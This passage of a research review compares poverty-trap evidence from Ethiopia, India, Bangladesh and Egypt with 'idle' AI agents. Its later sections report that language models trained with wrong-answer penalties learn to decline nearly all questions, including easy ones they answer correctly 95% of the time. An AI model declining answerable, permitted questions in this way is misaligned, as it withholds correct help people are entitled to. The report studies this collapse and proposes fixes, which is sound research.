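Even when declining works well, the model gives up some answers that would have been right. Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) measured this loss on hard mathematics problems in *Knowing When to Quit*. As a model writes out its reasoning, their system estimates how likely the final answer is to be right, and stops the model when the estimate falls below a fixed reward for stopping.

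The small model Phi-3 solved 16% of the problems when it answered all of them. When the system stopped it on 90% of the problems, Phi-3 was right on 64% of the rest, compared with 34% for the rival methods. Out of 100 problems, that means about 6 right answers and 4 wrong ones, instead of 16 and 84. Stopping the model therefore loses about 10 right answers and avoids about 80 wrong ones, which is worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about an eighth as much harm as a right one does good. It isn't worthwhile for someone who can check answers without effort.

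Training a model to decline can make it less able or less inclined to answer. The system also avoids this risk, because a small separate network makes the estimate and the model's own settings don't change, no matter how often the system stops the model.

### Telling a good refusal from a failure to learn

A high rate of declining doesn't show which kind of idleness a model has, even if the model could have solved many of the questions it declined. At a penalty of 4.5, a model should decline a question that it would get right 70% of the time.

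A more useful check is to make the model answer the questions it declined and sort them by how often it gets each one right. If it would be right more than 82% of the time on many of them, it is losing points by declining, and the payoffs don't explain why it does so. Sorting matters because an average of 60% could include many questions that the model nearly always gets right.

A second check is to change the stated penalty. Kalai and colleagues call a model behaviourally calibrated if, at each threshold, it answers when its chance of being right is above the threshold and declines otherwise. The four models in the 2026 study declined more often as the stated threshold rose, so they responded to the payoffs, but not enough to avoid negative scores at the higher penalties.

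For agents that move or play games, the equivalent test is to take a copy that already has the skill and train it under the unchanged reward. If idling is the best response to that reward, the copy will go idle too. The copy should start well above any plausible threshold, since one that starts just above it may fall back to idling. Mania and colleagues had suitable walkers, but restored the bonus only to score them and did not train them further with it.

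If the skilled copy also goes idle, the designer still has to decide whether that is a problem. A designer would want a robot to stand still if every available movement would damage it, but wouldn't want a humanoid to stand still in a walking task. If a skilled humanoid also stopped walking, more practice wouldn't help until someone changed the reward.

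## Is there a threshold? The evidence from poor households

A poor household that suddenly gains assets is like an idle agent that suddenly gains skill. If there is a threshold, only a gain that crosses it should last. Economists have looked for thresholds in data on cattle herds, village incomes and gifts of livestock, and they disagree about whether they have found any.

### Cattle herds in Ethiopia

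The Boran of southern Ethiopia keep nearly all their wealth as cattle, so the size of a family's herd closely measures its wealth. In *Stochastic Wealth Dynamics and Risk Management Among A Poor Population*, Lybbert, Barrett and colleagues (2002) studied the herds of 55 households from 1980 to 1997, a period with two major droughts. Herds below a threshold of 10 to 15 cattle tended to shrink to a single animal, while larger ones settled at 40 to 75. *Heterogeneous Wealth Dynamics* (Santos and Barrett, 2018) reports that the version published in 2004 put the threshold at 15 to 20 cattle, with larger herds settling at 35 to 40.

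A threshold of about this size fits the explanation given earlier, that a small herd can't make the seasonal journey to better pasture. Herders live on the animals' milk and blood along the way, and they need at least two cattle per family member to do so, or about 13 for an average family. A family with fewer has to stay near a settlement, where herds are hard to keep alive when the local rains fail.

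Few small herds recovered. In 150 of 171 cases, a household with fewer than 19 cattle was still below 19 a year later. After ten years, this was true in 36 of 39 cases. A general decline may explain part of this, since the median herd halved from 58 to 29 over the period.

The data also come from memory. In 1997, researchers asked extended families to reconstruct 17 years of births, deaths and sales, and so missed everyone who had already given up herding. Most of those people had owned very small herds. Their absence makes small herds look safer than they were, so it can't explain why the small herds in the data shrank, but it does make the exact position of the threshold uncertain.

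Santos and Barrett went back to the same communities and asked 115 herders to imagine owning a herd of a randomly chosen size. Each herder spread 20 stones across a board to show how large that herd might be a year later. Because the starting size was random, it was unrelated to the herder's skill or wealth. For years of good rain, the herders expected herds of all sizes to grow smoothly. Only their answers for bad years followed the curve that a threshold requires. Simulations based on these answers settled at roughly the same herd sizes as the real histories.

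But the threshold didn't apply to every herder. The least able quarter could expect to slide into poverty whatever the size of the herd they started with, so only the more able herders had two stable states. These are forecasts, not observed outcomes, and about a third of them were for herds of a size the herder had never managed.

### Thirty years of incomes in India

In *Poverty Traps, Convergence, and the Dynamics of Household Income*, Arunachalam and Shenoy (2017) calculated how likely households at each income level were to become poorer. This test doesn't require drawing the whole transition curve.

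If all households are heading for the same income, the chance of becoming poorer rises steadily with income, because a household far above the common level has probably had a lucky year. A threshold interrupts this rise. Suppose the two stable incomes are 100 and 400, with a threshold at 200. A household at 190 will probably fall back toward 100, while one at 210 will probably climb toward 400, so the chance of becoming poorer drops sharply at 200.

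Arunachalam and Shenoy looked for such a drop among rural Indian households surveyed in 1969, 1982 and 1999, and found none at any income. More than 60% of the households in the poorest quarter in 1969 had left it by 1982. In simulations, their test detected traps even when incomes were more erratic than in the real data.

The long gap between surveys is an advantage. Arunachalam and Shenoy describe a "poverty morass", in which poor households get richer slowly for years before their progress speeds up. In a survey lasting only a few years, this could look like a trap.

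Upper-caste households, though, were converging on nearly three times as much wealth as those from the Scheduled Castes and Tribes, the most disadvantaged groups. This fits the view that a poor family has a single stable level of wealth, set here by its social position.

### Cows for very poor women in Bangladesh

The best-known evidence for a threshold comes from a programme run by BRAC, a development organisation founded in Bangladesh. In 2007 it began offering very poor women a choice of productive assets worth about $490 at purchasing-power parity, which adjusts for local prices. Most of those eligible (91%) chose a cow. BRAC also provided training, and it helped with living costs for the first 40 weeks. Economists call this kind of package a graduation programme.

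Balboni and colleagues surveyed the same 6,000 very poor households in 2007, 2009, 2011, 2014 and 2018. Half of them, selected at random, received the assets in 2007, and the others had to wait until after 2011.

Over four years, women with less than 9,309 taka ($504) in household assets, including the cow, tended to lose assets, while those above that threshold tended to gain them. The gap between the groups was still widening after 11 years, by which time the women above the threshold had acquired land, moved from casual labour into better work and increased their spending.

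A median cow was worth 9,000 taka, so a household that received one needed only another 309 taka of assets, about $17, to be above the threshold. Balboni and colleagues suggest that something like a cart could be enough to put a household above it. A woman who can reach the market only by cart earns little from a cow if she doesn't have a cart.

BRAC allocated the cows at random, but not the carts that some women already owned. Women who already owned a little more might also have been more capable, which would explain their later success without any threshold. Balboni and colleagues tested this explanation in several ways. In villages that received no cows, households that started with slightly more tended to lose the extra, so having slightly more wasn't enough by itself to lead to growth. The pattern also remained after they allowed for education and other measurable differences.

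Even if the result is right, the escape it describes is modest. In the World Bank's *The dangers of taking theory too literally*, the economist David McKenzie points out that the upper stable state was only about $800 of assets, compared with $410 for the lower one. He thinks the women were poor mainly because they had almost no schooling and lived in the wrong place.

### A curve that depends on the logarithm

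Karlan, Raswan and Udry (2026), in *The Sisyphean Pursuit of Evidence for Poverty Traps*, drew the same kind of curve for seven similar programmes in Ethiopia, Ghana, Honduras, India, Pakistan, Peru and another part of Bangladesh. A threshold requires the curve to cross the diagonal from below, and none of the curves convincingly did. The researchers caution that noisy data could hide a threshold and that some transfers may have been too small to bring anyone near one.

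They then went back to the original Bangladesh data and questioned how Balboni and colleagues had measured growth. Economists often use logarithms for this, so that a few very rich households don't dominate the average. But about 8% of the households reported owning nothing after four years, and zero has no logarithm. Balboni and colleagues therefore divided assets by 1,000 taka and added 1 before taking the logarithm.

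The choice of 1,000 matters. In an invented example, ten households each start with 10,000 taka. Nine end up with 12,000 and one loses everything.

| Measure of assets | Value at the start | Average four years later | Apparent result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taka | 10,000 | 10,800 | Growth |
| log(taka/10,000 + 1) | 0.69 | 0.71 | Growth |
| log(taka/1,000 + 1) | 2.40 | 2.31 | Decline |
| log(taka + 1) | 9.21 | 8.45 | Decline |

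Every row covers the same households. The smaller the divisor, the more weight the average gives to the household that lost everything.

Karlan and colleagues found a similar pattern in the real data. Of the five measures they compared, only the original one produced a curve that crossed the diagonal from below. Households' assets grew on average at every starting level when measured in plain taka, but shrank at every starting level under the last measure in the table.

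Balboni and colleagues replied in May 2026 that the two kinds of measure suit different questions. Measures in taka describe a household of average productivity, while logarithms describe the median household, which may be doing worse. They also replaced the fixed 1,000 taka with the value of the cheapest asset that any poor household in the same sub-district owned, and the curve again crossed from below.

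The reply's proof about averages and medians holds only under conditions that may not apply here. It assumes that a household's productivity is unrelated to its current wealth, although the reply says that less productive people are probably over-represented among the poor. The proof's equation also does not allow for households that lose everything, and those households caused the problem.

### The price of a cow

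The other objection is that whether a household counted as above the threshold depended partly on where it lived. Balboni and colleagues valued each cow at the median price in the household's area, and these prices varied. In areas with nearly half the households, a cow alone was worth more than the threshold, so everyone there counted as above it even if they owned nothing else.

Karlan and colleagues found 1,549 households that had owned nothing before the transfer. Of these, 769 were above the threshold and 780 below it, only because local cow prices differed. None of them had a cart, so carts can't explain why the two groups then diverged in much the same way as in the full sample.

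Areas with expensive cows were generally richer and better educated, and fewer of them suffered from river erosion. The assets of very poor households that received no cow also grew faster in these areas. When Karlan and colleagues drew separate curves for areas with cheap and expensive cows, the steep section near the threshold disappeared.

Geography is therefore a serious rival explanation, but household wealth may still have mattered. After allowing for cow prices, Karlan and colleagues estimated that being above the threshold raised assets by about 14,800 taka after 11 years. The standard error was 11,200, so the result is consistent with both no effect and the original estimate of about 10,700.

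In their reply, Balboni and colleagues argue that some areas may contain traps even if others don't. They point out that the test Arunachalam and Shenoy used in India indicates a threshold in both the cheap-cow and the expensive-cow areas. Karlan and colleagues had obtained that result when they sorted households into tenths by wealth, but it disappeared when they used equally wide bands of wealth. They also found no long-term divergence around those thresholds.

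Both sides agree that the programme helped, raising assets, income and spending on average. But BRAC never randomly varied the size of the gift, so it is still unclear whether a slightly larger cow-and-cart bundle would by itself have changed a household's future.

### How a false threshold can appear

The reply by Balboni and colleagues also explains how a curve can look like a poverty trap when nobody is in one. Suppose there are two kinds of people. Each year, the wealth of the first kind moves halfway to 2, and the wealth of the second kind moves halfway to 10. Each person has a single stable level, so there is no threshold.

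Most people with little wealth will be of the first kind. If nine-tenths of the people with 4 units are of that kind, the group's average wealth falls to 3.4 the next year. If nine-tenths of the people with 8 units are of the second kind, the average there rises to 8.6. A researcher who plotted these averages would see wealth shrinking at 4 and growing at 8, and conclude that there was a threshold in between.

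A random gift shows the mistake. If a charity gives 4 units to people who have 4, they now have 8, but their average wealth falls to 5.4 the next year because the gift hasn't changed what kind of people they are.

The average curve can also stay above the diagonal if enough people are doing well, hiding a smaller group who are trapped. So the seven curves without a crossing are weak evidence against traps, just as one curve with a crossing is weak evidence for them.

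### An experiment that varied the size of the gift

Assaad, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *How Big Does a “Big Push” Need to Be?*, ran the experiment that was missing in Bangladesh. They worked with 3,469 poor households in 435 small settlements in Assiut and Sohag, the two poorest governorates of Egypt, and assigned each settlement at random to one of three groups:

- 1,687 households received assets worth 11,000 Egyptian pounds, about $700.
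- 773 households received assets worth half as much.
- 1,009 households received nothing.

The programme lasted 18 months. Most households chose goats or sheep, since even the full sum was too small to buy a cow. Both groups that received assets also got training, coaching and eight months of cash support. The half group got home visits once a month instead of every two weeks, and 300 pounds a month in cash instead of 400. The trial therefore compares a full programme with a smaller one, and doesn't isolate the value of the animals.

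Both versions of the programme increased households' assets and spending. After 40 months, the researchers reached all but 6 or 7% of the households. Households in the comparison group owned assets worth 6,654 pounds on average. The full programme raised this by 13,161 pounds and the half programme by 8,156. Monthly spending was 4 to 5% higher in both programme groups than in the comparison group, with no clear difference between the two programmes.

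These totals include what remained of the original gift, so they don't show whether wealth kept growing afterwards. To find out, Assaad and colleagues subtracted the gift and everything the household had owned before. At the prices of the final survey, the two gifts were worth 11,642 and 5,821 pounds. If a household with no assets faced a threshold between those sums, its wealth should have grown after the full gift and shrunk after the half gift.

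The table gives the growth after the gift, in pounds, compared with similar households that received nothing.

| Household's wealth before the programme | Half gift | Full gift |
|---|---|---|
| No productive assets (poorest half) | +911 | −3,098 |
| Next tenth | +1,563 | −3,228 |
| Next tenth | +3,678 | +3,872 |
| Next tenth | +7,842 | +7,126 |
| Next tenth | +5,522 | +1,715 |
| Richest tenth | +10,511 | −2,720 |

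In five of the six rows, wealth grew less after the full gift than after the half gift, and in the other row the two were almost equal. Many of the figures are imprecise, but the difference across all households is clear. Wealth grew by 2,306 pounds more than in the comparison group after the half gift, and by 1,070 pounds less after the full gift. A threshold in the tested range would produce the opposite pattern.

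The half-gift column also shows why comparing households by their own starting wealth is misleading. Growth mostly rises down the column, from 911 pounds for households that began with nothing to 10,511 for the richest tenth. But households that started richer also differed in other ways, such as having more adults of working age, so this pattern doesn't show that wealth has to pass a certain level before it starts to grow. When the extra wealth came from a lottery, it brought no extra growth.

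To explain this, Assaad and colleagues looked at what the women did with the gift. Those who received the full amount took up more activities meant mainly to feed their families, such as keeping goats for milk and meat, but not significantly more aimed at the market. They may have used the extra money to spread their risks rather than to expand. Outcomes in the full-gift group did vary slightly less, but the difference could be due to chance.

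### What the Egyptian trial cannot rule out

For a household that started with nothing, the trial could detect only a threshold between 5,821 and 11,642 pounds. Even the half gift would have taken the household past any lower threshold, which would still create a trap, but one that is cheap to escape.

A threshold above 11,642 is harder to rule out. A cow in the area cost about 27,500 pounds, and in Bangladesh the disputed threshold was slightly more than the price of a cow. Suppose the poorest Egyptian households had a low stable state at 9,000 pounds and a threshold near 27,500. The half gift would leave them below the stable state, so their wealth would grow. The full gift would leave them above it but still below the threshold, so their wealth would shrink. The top row of the table shows this pattern, but a single stable level with no trap would also produce it.

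One finding counts against the idea that the price of a cow is a barrier poor households can't overcome. The programme gave nobody cows or buffaloes, yet many women later acquired them. In the comparison group, 9% of the women were looking after such animals mainly for their family's own use, compared with about 23% in the half group and 26% in the full group. Some of them evidently started with goats and sheep and worked up to the larger animals.

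The results are also averages, which could hide a few trapped households. Assaad and colleagues used machine learning to search for households that would benefit more from the full gift. Growth appeared to be higher after the full gift for the two-fifths that looked most promising, by about 5,600 pounds in the top fifth. The estimate is very imprecise, and they accept that they can't exclude a threshold for these households. But these households were richer than average to begin with, so they are not the people a trap is supposed to hold back.

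Evidence from other programmes doesn't settle whether a threshold exists. Kondylis and Loeser (2021), in *Intervention Size and Persistence*, combined 38 estimates from 14 countries and found that the effects of larger cash transfers didn't last any longer. They note that either poverty traps or falling returns to investment could explain this. IFPRI's *Can simpler cheaper poverty graduation programs still deliver* (2026) describes a low-cost programme in rural Ethiopia that modestly raised savings and livestock income but brought no lasting improvement in spending or food security. The transfers may have been too small to lift households over a threshold, or there may be no threshold and small transfers may just have small effects.

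### How many households are trapped?

Some households may be trapped and others not. Edward Jee's *Traps and Transfers* (2025) estimates how many are trapped, using 27 randomised experiments with cash or assets that covered 75,000 households in 17 countries.

Jee estimates a separate transition curve for each kind of household instead of relying on the average curve. To do this, Jee first estimates how much households produce with different amounts of assets, then how much they consume at each level of wealth and ability, and combines the two. A simulation then shows whether each curve has more than one stable state.

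In 60% of the studies, the curve for an average household had several stable states. But within a typical study, only about 25% of households were trapped. Jee, in *Escaping the Poverty Trap*, gives two reasons for the gap. First, some households are productive enough to escape from any starting point, while others are so unproductive that they would return to a low level after any gift. Second, some households save enough to cross the threshold.

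Other authors describe these results with different numbers. Assaad and colleagues repeat the figure of 60%, whereas Balboni and colleagues write that "roughly half" of the studies show increasing returns that lead to several stable states. Out of 27 studies, 60% is about 16 and half is 13 or 14, so they differ by only two or three studies. The 25% is a share of households rather than studies, so it doesn't conflict with either figure. It is also near the top of Jee's range, which is 10% to 26% depending on the details of the method.

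A bigger conflict is with Karlan and colleagues, who found no convincing crossing in any of eight programmes. They looked at averages in the raw data, which can hide a trapped minority. Jee can find such a minority, but only by making assumptions about ability, which nobody observes directly. One assumption is that a more able household produces proportionally more at every level of assets. Jee considers this reasonable in villages, where people have few ways to make a living, but less so in towns. Another, about how well past income reveals ability, can't be tested directly. Assaad and colleagues add that Jee still has to compare households with different amounts of wealth, the comparison that proved misleading in Egypt.

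Some of Jee's results fit the idea of a costly first step. Households just above the estimated threshold were 42% more likely to own a cow than those just below it, but ownership of chickens, which people can buy one at a time, hardly differed. For the Bangladesh programme, Jee puts the average threshold at $547, close to the original $504. Both estimates use the same data, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

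Given these studies, a threshold that holds most poor people back seems unlikely. A trap for a minority is still plausible, especially where people depend on a single kind of asset, as the Boran do.

### The same test for idle agents

The Egyptian design would work for agents too. A researcher could make several hundred copies of one agent that has settled into idling and randomly assign each copy to receive no help, a small amount or a large amount, where help means training on examples of the task done well. The researcher would then measure each copy's skill by making it attempt the task, train all the copies by reward under identical rules, and measure their skill again. As in Egypt, the important result is the growth in skill after the help has ended.

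In the worked model, with an exploration floor of 0.02 and some forgetting, the idle agent was stuck at a skill of 0.17, the threshold was about 0.31, and a practised agent settled at 0.91. The table compares pairs of pushes, each given to an agent that starts at 0.17 and still tries only 2% of the time.

| Skill added by the two pushes | Later growth after the smaller push | Later growth after the larger push |
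|---|---|---|
| 0.05 and 0.10 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| 0.10 and 0.20 | −0.10 | +0.54 |
| 0.20 and 0.30 | +0.54 | +0.44 |

All three rows describe the same trapped agent, but the trap is visible only in the middle one. In the other two, growth is lower after the larger push, as it was in Egypt. Testing two sizes of push is therefore not enough to detect a trap unless the researcher already knows roughly where the threshold is. With agents, it would be easy to test twenty.

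Experiments with agents also avoid the problem that people differ from one another, since all the copies start out identical. Luck during training will still make the copies diverge, so the researcher should report both their average skill and how many end up working. If half of them recovered and half went idle, the average alone might not show it.

Training on good examples is likely to make an agent try more often as well as more skilfully, a complication with no counterpart in Egypt. The threshold in the worked model depends on both, so the researcher would need to vary them separately, for example by resetting some copies to their old rate of trying after the extra training. It would also help to include some copies with nearly perfect skill. If even those went idle, the rewards would be the cause and there would be no threshold to find.

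Two of the training studies described earlier used parts of this design. Shi and colleagues varied the agents' initial inclinations but not their initial skill. Mei and Osband varied how long networks spent learning a wrong answer, and with the ordinary update, the networks that spent longer finished with more errors. A threshold could explain this, but so could slow recovery, because a network that starts further behind would then also finish further behind. Measuring how much each network improved from its starting point, and training some of them for much longer, would help to distinguish the two explanations.

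## Does idling cut off learning? The evidence from language models

In the worked model, an agent that idles stops practising and so stops improving. The closest test of this in large neural networks is *Abstention as an Action* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of language models that came to decline questions they could still answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues trained pairs of identical models, changing one thing about the second model's training, and followed both for 8,000 steps.

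### Silence within ten steps

Models from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models, answered short factual questions. Under the scoring rule described earlier, a wrong answer carried a penalty of 4.5, so a model should have answered only when it was more than about 82% sure. Each reply had to begin with one of two markers, one for answering and one for declining, which let the researchers read off the exact probability of answering. For 80% of the training questions, the model's answers were right only 15% to 35% of the time, and for the other 20%, at least 90% of the time.

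Che and colleagues then tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 500 easy questions that it had not trained on. Before training, its median probability of answering them was 1.000. After ten steps it was at most 0.008 in all three runs, and by step 8,000 it was at most 0.00002.

When forced to answer each question 256 times, the model was right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had not become worse at answering them. Under this rule, an answer with a 95% chance of being right earns about 0.7 points on average, and the model gave that up on almost every easy question.

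The control runs used the same starting point, questions and random draws, but the hard questions carried no reward signal. The model's median probability of answering the easy questions was 1.000 at every check. The rewards on the hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering the easy ones.

Che and colleagues ran the 7-billion-parameter model only once. It declined more often from the start. When given the option of declining, it answered about half of the questions it was able to answer. It too collapsed by step 10, and its median probability of answering stayed near 0.0001 for some 6,000 steps, then recovered to 1.0 between the checks at steps 6,310 and 7,943. The mean was only 0.65, so the model was still declining many easy questions. The control started from the same point and reached 0.93 within ten steps.

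The larger model's silence was therefore metastable. The smaller model had not recovered when its runs ended at step 8,000, but the theory behind the experiment predicts that it would eventually recover after a long wait.

### Why the pull back fades too

Developers usually train language models with a KL penalty, which discourages the model from drifting away from its original version. The name comes from the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The original small model answered nearly everything, so the penalty should have pulled the trained model back toward answering. But Che and colleagues prove that this pull fades along with the reward signal.

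As in the two-action examples earlier, rewards move the internal score behind the model's probability of answering, p, in proportion to p(1 − p) times the average gain or loss from answering. The KL penalty moves it in proportion to

p(1 − p) × penalty strength × distance from the original score

Both contain the factor p(1 − p), which is close to zero when the model almost never answers. The penalty contains this factor because it averages over the model's current behavior. If the model answers once in 10,000 times, its answers barely affect that average, however different that rate is from the original one.

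Suppose, in rounded numbers, that the model has a 25% chance of answering a hard question correctly and a 95% chance for an easy one. Answering a hard question then loses 3.1 points on average, and answering an easy one gains 0.7. With four hard questions for every easy one, the average answer loses 2.36 points. Suppose also that the original model answered 88% of the time and that the penalty strength is 0.01, within the usual range. If all questions share one score, the two forces on it have the following sizes.

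| Probability of answering | Push from the rewards | Pull back toward the original model |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.59 | +0.0050 |
| 1% | −0.023 | +0.00065 |
| 0.01% | −0.00024 | +0.000011 |

The pull grows slightly relative to the push as the score moves further from its original value, but in this example the two would balance only when the probability of answering had fallen to about 10⁻¹⁰¹. The total KL penalty for declining everything is also small, at about 0.02 points, while the model avoids losing about 2 points for wrong answers.

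A bonus for varied behaviour has the same weakness, since its effect on the score also contains p(1 − p). A KL penalty calculated in the opposite direction would work better, though standard training doesn't use it. It averages over the original model's behaviour, so that model's many answers still count after the new model stops answering.

At the end of the small-model runs, Che and colleagues measured both forces on a fixed batch of questions. The reward signal was 0 and the pull was below 0.000000001, while the reward signal in the control was 108 at the same step. Developers usually watch a graph of average reward, where this failure looks like learning because the average rises from well below zero toward zero as the model goes silent.

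### How hard questions silence easy ones

In the theory, the collapse needs three conditions, and removing any one of them prevents it:

- Answering everything loses points on average.
- The questions share parameters, so an update prompted by one question changes the model's behaviour on others.
- Declining is an action that the model can choose during training.

The second condition spreads the damage to easy questions. A single score shared by all questions would follow the average, so it would fall for the easy questions along with the rest. If each question had its own score, the scores for easy questions would rise and those for hard ones would fall, and the model would end up declining only the questions it should.

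A real model lies between these extremes, since it has some internal signal of how likely it is to be right. In the theory, the score has a shared part and a part that depends on this confidence, which can vary only within fixed limits. The shared part falls quickly. The confidence-dependent part could restore answers to the easy questions, but its updates also contain p(1 − p), so it grows very slowly. In one simulation, training ten times longer added only about 1.1 to it, which at most triples the odds of answering at one end of the confidence scale relative to the other. The model recovers once its few remaining answers are mostly to questions it gets right, because answering is then rewarded on average.

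The same shortage of answers keeps the model from getting better at the hard questions. In another simulation, Che and colleagues let training improve the answers themselves. Answering every question would have been worthwhile if the average chance of being right had risen by 0.27, but it rose by only 0.005 while the model was silent. In the real models, idling cut off learning about when to answer but left existing knowledge almost intact.

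### What happens to the penalty in a group

In the full-model experiments, Che and colleagues compared each reply's reward with the average reward of the other replies to the same question. GRPO, the more common method, also divides that difference by the spread of rewards in the group, which changes the rule the model learns.

Suppose a model produces 16 replies to one question. It declines in 15 of them and answers wrongly in one, for a penalty of 4.5. The average reward is −0.28 and the standard deviation is 1.09, so the wrong answer's advantage, the number that decides how strongly training discourages it, is

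(−4.5 + 0.28) / 1.09 = −3.87

| Reward for the single answer | Group average | Standard deviation | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 (right) | 0.06 | 0.24 | +3.87 |
| −1 | −0.06 | 0.24 | −3.87 |
| −4.5 | −0.28 | 1.09 | −3.87 |
| −9 | −0.56 | 2.18 | −3.87 |

A larger penalty increases the spread by as much as it increases the loss, so its size cancels out and the advantage is always plus or minus the square root of 15. Once answers are rare, the model trains as if the penalty for a wrong answer were 1 point, and the confidence needed to make answering worthwhile falls from 82% to 50%.

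Under the intended rule, the model should decline a question that it gets right 70% of the time. If it answers such a question only about once in a hundred times, those answers have an average advantage of +1.55, and training makes them more common. Once answers are common enough for several to appear in each group, the size of the penalty matters again and training makes them less common. The answer rate settles in between, at a level that depends on how many replies the developer samples. Raising the penalty would therefore not completely stop the model from guessing on such questions.

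This doesn't prevent the collapse when questions share parameters. In the mixture above, 39% of all answers would be right, which is below even the lower threshold of 50%, so the average push is still toward declining to answer. But the collapse slows once there is only about one answer per group, from the 1/t² rate described earlier for GRPO to 1/t. Che and colleagues tested this switch by training a small decision layer on top of a frozen model. When they raised the group size from 64 to 256, the answering rate at which the switch happened fell by a factor of 3.79, close to the predicted 4.

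### Discarding the idle groups

If the model declines in all 16 replies, every reward is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the model learns nothing from the group. When the model answers 1 time in 1,000, this happens in 98.4% of groups. An obvious remedy, used by a popular method called DAPO, is to discard these groups and keep sampling until every group in the batch has varied rewards.

Discarding groups that contain no answer makes each update larger but doesn't improve what the model learns per reply. Only about one group in 63 contains an answer, so filling one place in the batch takes about 1,000 replies instead of 16. The update is then about 63 times as strong but needs about 63 times as many replies. The discarded groups contributed nothing to the update, so leaving them out doesn't change its average direction. If that direction was toward declining, the model learns to decline in fewer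 steps.

Discarding groups also weakens the pull toward the original model, because training applies the KL penalty once per step and now takes far fewer steps for the same number of replies. Developers also limit how long the system may keep sampling. When Che and colleagues tried this filter, it reached that limit on the first step.

### Reporting confidence instead of declining

Che and colleagues propose a fix that removes the third condition. During training, the model answers every question and reports its confidence, c, as a number from 0 to 1. A separate rule, applied only after training, withholds answers with c below 0.82.

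The reward for reporting a confidence of c is 1 − (outcome − c)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This formula, known as the Brier score, gives the highest average reward when c equals the true chance of being right, q. Training pushes c toward q with strength 2(q − c). If a model that is right 95% of the time reports a confidence of 0, the push is 1.9. Nothing reduces this push, because the model answers every time and so keeps getting evidence.

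The Brier score alone would favor deliberate errors over honest attempts. A model with a 30% chance of being right earns 0.79 on average if it tries to answer correctly and honestly reports 0.3, but it earns 1 if it deliberately answers wrongly and reports 0. Che and colleagues therefore added 2 points for each right answer, which raises the average for the honest attempt to 1.39 and leaves the deliberate error at 1.

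In a simulation of a model that could judge its own knowledge well, the best possible policy answered 47% of the questions. The simulated model answered none after training with the penalty, but after training with the confidence report it answered 44% and earned 97% of the available points.

The real models improved too. In the smaller one, the share of answers that passed the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. The larger one finished with 98% passing and 94% accuracy. In both, a small added component estimated confidence from the model's internal state, so it is unclear whether training would work as well if the models stated their confidence in words.

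Rewarding honest confidence isn't enough to prevent the collapse if some range of confidence levels still provides no training signal. When the researchers gave the same score to every confidence level below the threshold, the simulated model's confidence slid to the edge of that range and stayed there.

### Where similar rewards have worked

All of these experiments used one family of models and short questions, and Che and colleagues built the training mixture to meet the first condition. Their models declined by choosing a single marker. Nobody has tested whether the same thing happens when a model declines in its own words partway through a reply.

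Other researchers have rewarded declining without such trouble. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) set the penalty for a wrong answer at 1 and trained with GRPO. On questions accompanied by retrieved web pages, wrong answers from Meta's open model Llama 3.1 8B fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and right answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%. The model declined only 24% of the questions. *TIAR* used the same starting rule and also preserved accuracy, but it trained on only 656 questions for 20 steps, with one run per setting.

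Che and colleagues see no contradiction. With a penalty of 1, dividing by the spread leaves the intended threshold at 50%. Retrieved pages also make right answers more common, so answering every question may gain points on average. The Llama figures are consistent with this, because right answers outnumbered wrong ones before training.

Wei and colleagues also found that when they replaced the language model that graded the answers with a simple rule-based grader, the trained model declined about 96% of the questions and got almost none right. They attribute this to the simple grader being unable to recognise partly correct answers. If it rejected many good answers, it would also have made answering seem unrewarding, which is the first condition for collapse.

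But the first condition can't be the whole explanation. Without retrieved pages, Qwen2.5-7B initially got 31% of the same test right and 48% wrong, so answering lost points overall. After training, it declined 66% of the questions and still got 25% right. If it also trained without the pages, it met the first condition and became more cautious without declining every question.

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a further problem with the same reward, an "abstention trap". In training on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, most of the groups of replies that shaped the model's tendency to decline contained only wrong answers and refusals. In a group with six wrong answers and two refusals, each refusal has an advantage of +1.73, even though the model may never have given a right answer that could compete.

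The method has two stages. For part of the data in the first stage, the model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, so groups of attempts without a right answer have no effect on training. In the second stage, declining earns 1 if every attempt at the question failed and −1 if any succeeded. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B. The final column, added for this report, shows right answers minus wrong ones.

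| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | −16.6 |
| 1 for right, 0 otherwise | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 12.6 |
| 1 for right, 0 for declining, −1 for wrong | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 23.4 |
| Two-stage method | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.0 |

The model that could decline did much better than the one trained to answer everything on the score in the final column, which the reward was meant to raise. It did so despite getting only 35% of the questions right, compared with 56% for the other model. The two-stage method beat the cautious model by only 2.6 points. So most of the cautious model's refusals were worthwhile, as the payoff view would predict, and only a small part look like a trap. Qwen2.5-7B declined even more of the questions (83%), and its share of correct answers fell from 23% to 12%.

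The size of the average loss may explain why some models stop answering and others only become cautious. Before training, this Llama model's answers lost an average of about 0.2 points each. In the example based on Che and colleagues' mixture, they lost an average of 2.4 points each, because the penalty was higher and most of the questions were hard.

That condition may still be common. Che and colleagues cite a public test of factual knowledge on which, at its launch in 2025, at least 33 of more than 36 leading models gave more wrong answers than right ones. They calculate that, with a penalty of 1, training on such questions would initially push these models toward declining to answer. This assumes that the models decline because their confidence is low, and not for other reasons such as safety rules. An initial push toward declining is also much weaker evidence than a collapse would be.

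### When failed attempts count against tools

Many language models can call tools, for example by writing a search query or code that another program runs. Not calling a tool is also an idle option. If early calls are clumsy, we might expect training to make the model stop calling tools.

*When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes how that pressure can arise. In the common training method it examines, every token (word fragment) of an attempt gets the same credit, which depends only on whether the final answer was right. A successful search therefore gets negative credit if a later arithmetic mistake makes the answer wrong. The total credit for tool calls across a group of attempts is negative if wrong attempts contain more tool-call tokens per turn than right ones.

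This can happen even when most attempts succeed. Suppose three of four attempts are right and all have the same number of turns. Each right attempt then has an advantage of 0.58 and the wrong one has −1.73. If each right attempt contains 40 tokens of tool calls and the wrong one contains 60, the total credit is

3 × 40 × 0.58 − 60 × 1.73 ≈ −35

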